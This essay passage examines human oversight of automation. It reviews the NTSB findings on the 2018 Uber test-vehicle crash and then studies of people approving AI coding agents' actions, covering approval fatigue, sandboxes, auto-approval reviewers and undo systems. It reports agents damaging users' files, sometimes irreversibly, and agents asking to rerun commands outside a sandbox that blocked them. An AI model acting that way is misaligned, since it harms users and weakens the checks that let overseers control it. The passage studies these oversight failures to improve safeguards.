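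Extra time can help less than expected for other reasons. Eight hours of checking may tire the overseer, although in this example his average detection rate would have to fall by half, to 35%, to cancel the benefit of doubling his time. He may also spend the extra time on something else, or check each output no more carefully than before. The model does not count correct outputs that he wrongly rejects, and he could reject more of them as he checks more.

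## Two field cases: a test-vehicle crash and approval of AI agents' actions

Outside the laboratory, organisations usually combine training, rules, staffing and machine design, and often change several at once. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian while its trained operator was looking at her phone on a quiet drive. People who supervise AI agents, by contrast, get so many approval requests that some stop reading them. Both cases show how the measures interact in practice, but neither shows how much any one of them helps.

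### A trained operator who stopped watching

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) was testing the car's automated driving system on public roads, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the drive from phone records and the car's data and cameras.

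According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", discarding its record of her movement each time, so it could not predict her path. It detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. ATG had designed it to delay braking for one second in such situations, in case of a false alarm, and relied on the operator to act. The system alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before impact, and she began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

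The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the drive. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. Before the crash she looked down for about five seconds, then up about one second before impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding in time to prevent the crash.

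She had completed a three-week training programme, which covered the system's limitations and ended with a week alongside a mentor. On a closed course, scenarios with motorised dummies taught trainees to watch for people crossing away from crosswalks, as the pedestrian did in this crash. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test. She had since completed the route 73 times with the system in control, and ATG had given her an award for her performance. The NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge of the system as a factor.

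ATG also banned operators from using phones, on penalty of dismissal. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the video, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Between April 2017 and February 2018, ATG found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. It dismissed nine and gave the other nine remedial training, although it had already gone over the rule with operators in their first week. Supervisors checked so little video that other operators may have broken the rule without being caught. The NTSB found no sign that anyone at ATG had looked at video of the Tempe operator before the crash.

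The case shows that a trained overseer who knows the rules and the hazard can still stop monitoring. The training may still have helped other operators, but nobody knows how many watched the road more carefully because of it.

### From two operators to one

When the operator joined ATG in June 2017, each test car carried two people. One sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over, while the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and note unusual events. In September and October 2017, ATG merged the two jobs. It told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more cars.

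The remaining operator had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, note unusual events on the tablet, and take over in an emergency. The NTSB concluded that the tablet had simplified the work, but that removing the second person had increased the demands on the operator and taken away a safeguard.

The added duty of note-taking probably did not distract her at the moment of the crash. She last used the tablet about 19 minutes earlier, and nothing on it needed her attention after that. She was looking at a phone, which was not part of her job, so giving that duty back to a colleague would not have removed the distraction.

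A second operator might also have helped by spotting the pedestrian or by making it awkward for the first to watch television at work. The NTSB similarly describes the second operator as another means of detecting hazards and a reminder of the first operator's responsibilities. In the experiments on two-person crews, adding a person did not reduce errors, which is a reason to doubt that a second operator would have helped detect hazards. The experiments are a poor guide to whether a second operator would have discouraged watching television, because the participants were supervised and had no show to watch.

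### Was it complacency?

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone distracted her. It also blamed ATG for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively and lacking adequate measures against automation complacency. It called her prolonged distraction a typical effect of that complacency.

If complacency means monitoring a system less than its failure rate warrants, the operator was complacent, since ATG was testing an unfinished system that it expected to make mistakes. It is less certain that she was complacent because she trusted the system. The show was already playing when the car reached public roads, so her attention did not simply drift during an uneventful drive. She may have learned from dozens of earlier trips that looking away was safe, but she may also have been bored or have learned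 that nobody checked the cameras.

The right remedy depends on which explanation is correct. If she trusted the system too much, letting her experience more of its failures might have helped. If she was bored, a shorter watch or a more active role would have been better. If she did not expect anyone to catch her, ATG needed to enforce its rule. A record of how her phone use changed as she gained experience could help distinguish between these explanations.

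Managers can also become less careful when a machine seems to be working well. In a separate statement, the NTSB's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called ATG's decision to do without a second operator another case of automation complacency.

### Many changes and no comparison

ATG stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. By the time it resumed in December 2018, it had changed the car, the operator's job and the training:

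| | At the time of the crash | When testing resumed |
|---|---|---|
| People in the car | One, who monitored and took notes | Two, with the one in the driver's seat only monitoring |
| Training | At least three weeks | A new course of at least three weeks, with more on distraction and on communication between the two operators |
| Checks on attention | Recorded video that supervisors rarely watched | A camera system that sounds a chime when the operator looks away for several seconds and alerts a supervisor |
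| Time in the driver's seat | Up to 10 hours, with a break after 4.5 at most | Up to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2 |
| Volvo's own emergency braking | Off while ATG's system was driving | On |
| ATG's emergency braking | Delayed by one second, and not used just to soften a crash | Immediate, including to soften a crash |
| Top speed in tests | 45 mph | 25 mph |

ATG also created a safety department and had operators sign the phone policy individually. The NTSB said only that the second operator and the live monitoring had begun to address the lack of oversight.

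Even if ATG had no further serious crashes, nobody could say which change was responsible. ATG introduced the changes together and kept no cars on the old arrangements for comparison. It also moved the tests to a one-mile loop with a 25 mph limit, which would have made a fatal crash less likely even with the same operators and training.

Fatal crashes are also too rare for a useful comparison. ATG's cars had travelled the Tempe route about 50,000 times by the time of this crash. Even if the true rate were one fatal crash per 50,000 trips, ATG would need about 150,000 similar trips without one to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen. It could learn more quickly from more frequent outcomes, such as how long operators look away from the road, although these only partly indicate whether operators would react in time.

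The evidence for the changes to the car is better because engineers could test them separately. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements with the car's own emergency braking switched on and no response from the driver. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, recreated the conditions on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard Volvo either avoided it or slowed down significantly before hitting it.

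These results agree with the hierarchy of controls, although Volvo's simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and both tests recreated a known crash. Nobody ran a similar test of the same operator with a colleague beside her or a supervisor watching, so the investigation supports redesigning the car more strongly than it supports any particular redesign of the operator's job.

### Asking permission

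An AI coding agent uses a language model to carry out a programming task in many steps. If a developer asks it to fix a bug, it may read files, edit some of them, install software and run tests. Before some of these steps, it shows a *permission prompt*, which describes the action and lets the developer allow or refuse it. Permission prompts are a form of role design because they determine what the overseer judges and when.

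The prompts also interrupt someone who has other work to do. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the user must pursue their own goal while judging whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The paper describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who repeatedly approve prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. About 48% of the 107 said they read agents' permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said reading every request would defeat the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

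About 77% of them said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete something or gain wider powers, and 64% said they did so when a request was unexpected. Skimming requests to read files and looking closely at requests to delete them is a sensible use of limited attention. The AutoCAMS operators did much the same when they skipped the optional readings and kept opening the essential ones.

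All these figures are self-reported, and people may overstate how carefully they read. The researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and online communities, and more than half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The survey is therefore more reliable as evidence that people handle prompts in different ways than as an estimate of how common each way is.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a figure from another source that users of Claude Code, the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, approve 93% of permission prompts. The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are paying attention, though it is often taken as a sign of fatigue. If 1% of an agent's requests are harmful, a perfect overseer approves the other 99%. Someone who approves 93% is refusing some harmless requests and could still be approving every harmful one. To judge how well people oversee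 an agent, an organisation has to count approvals of harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones separately.

### When something goes wrong with the files

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from GitHub, where developers share code and report faults. Of the 290, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

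The researchers identified a problem with the user's review in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt did not give the user enough information to judge the action. Some reports had both problems.

These two problems need different solutions. A user who has turned off the prompts is not checking anything, but might turn them back on if there were fewer. A user who receives an uninformative prompt may be paying full attention and still be unable to decide, for example when asked to approve a setup script without seeing which files it will change. More time or a warning about automation bias will not help much if the necessary information is missing from the screen. The user would have to know how to find it elsewhere, or the designers would have to show it.

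The reports cannot show how much riskier it is to let an agent act without asking. The 80 auto-approved cases make up about 28% of the total. If developers auto-approve actions in about 28% of all sessions, those sessions lead to reports no more often than others do. If the share is only 10%, they lead to reports about three and a half times as often. Even then, the setting might not be the cause, because developers may choose it for different kinds of work.

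User review was also the least common of the three sources of trouble that Zhong and colleagues counted. Of the 290 reports, 168 involved faults by the AI model and 218 involved weaknesses in the software that runs its commands, with many reports in more than one group. The researchers analysed 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and checked its output, so the counts themselves depend on human review of an AI's work.

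In the reports that showed how quickly users noticed the harm, 83% of users noticed it immediately. The true share is probably lower, because people do not report harm they have not noticed. Noticing the harm also did not always help. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the researchers could judge recovery, 40% involved some irreversible loss.

People can also miss an agent's mistakes while they are actively checking its work. In an experiment reported in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that produced correct code, code with a hidden defect, or code that visibly failed. They readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, and those who missed them were often highly confident. Some made only general checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence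 of the defect but misinterpreted it.

This experiment tested the review of finished work rather than approval of individual actions, but it suggests that moving the check to the end of the task will not be enough unless the overseer also knows what to test. 52% of the practitioners surveyed by Salerno and colleagues said they check the result after the agent has finished.

### What replaces the missing prompts

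Fewer prompts mean less work for the overseer and less reason to approve everything. But each prompt removed is one fewer chance for a person to refuse an action, so safety depends on what replaces it.

One replacement is a sandbox, which restricts the files and systems the agent can reach, so the user can let the agent act freely inside it. Of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, three offered a sandbox as an option, two switched it on by default and one had none.

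A sandbox does not protect whatever it lets the agent change. Among the cases of harm or demonstrated attack where the researchers could tell whether the damage stayed within the project the agent was working on, it did in 58%. An agent usually needs to edit the project's files to be useful, and a sandbox that allows this would not have prevented most of that damage. Sandboxes are also meant to reduce prompts, but they sometimes blocked legitimate work, such as running tests, and the agent then asked to repeat the command outside the sandbox. These repeated requests led some users to switch the sandbox off entirely.

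Another option is an *auto mode*, in which software decides which actions can go ahead without the user. Suppose that a person who sees every request refuses a share *d* of the harmful ones. An automated reviewer now passes on a share *r* of the harmful requests, and the person, who has fewer prompts to read, refuses a share *d*′ of those. The new arrangement stops more harmful actions only if

*r* × *d*′ > *d*

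In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them harmful, and a tired user refuses three of the ten. An automated reviewer then sends the user only 100 requests, including eight of the harmful ones, and approves the rest. If the user refuses five of the eight, the arrangement is safer and less work. But if the reviewer sends the user only four harmful requests and the user refuses the same proportion, an average of 2.5 are stopped, fewer than without the reviewer. The user sees 90% fewer prompts in both cases, so that reduction alone is not evidence of safety. A reviewer that could also block actions itself would do better.

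In the example, harmful requests rise from 1% of prompts to 8%, which may make *d*′ higher than *d*, since people in visual search experiments missed fewer targets when targets were more common. But the user may assume that the automated reviewer has already dealt with anything dangerous.

Users could also write their own rules in advance about what an agent may do. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People's own rules blocked fewer actions that went beyond the agent's task than case-by-case approval or an automated reviewer did. One reason may be that people set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to answer prompts. They then explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the task.

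Zhong and colleagues propose that people review the effects of an agent's commands rather than the commands themselves. Their system, YoloFS, holds the agent's changes to files in a temporary area until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect what each command changed and undo its own mistakes. At the end of the task, the user sees a list of the remaining changes and can reject them. YoloFS still asks the user before the agent accesses sensitive files, because nobody can undo a password leak.

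This design addresses the problem of uninformative prompts. In tests on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents corrected the damage themselves in eight. In the other three, the changes remained in the temporary area, where a user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer decisions from the user, and agents succeeded as often as before.

These results show that the system preserves the chance to catch a harmful change, but not how often a person would take that chance. A long list of edited files at the end of a working day could become one more thing people approve without reading, and participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed defects in work they had the chance to examine.

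### Training the people who approve

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that organisations rotate overseers, train them to recognise signs of fatigue, and help them keep up their skills in the work itself. They also want developers of AI agents to add deliberate pauses at important points and make it easier for users to follow what is happening. They base these proposals on earlier research into automation and do not report testing them.

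The studies of coding agents described here did not test training either, but they suggest what it would need to cover. Teaching developers that agents make mistakes may not be enough. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees said they knew about the problem of accepting work without proper checks, and blamed a lack of discipline rather than awareness. For people who check the work but miss a defect, practice designing tests that would expose it seems more promising than another warning.

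Researchers could test such practice and a redesigned approval screen in one factorial experiment, planting harmful requests in a sandbox where approving one would do no damage. They would need to follow the developers for months, because some practitioners report becoming less careful over time.
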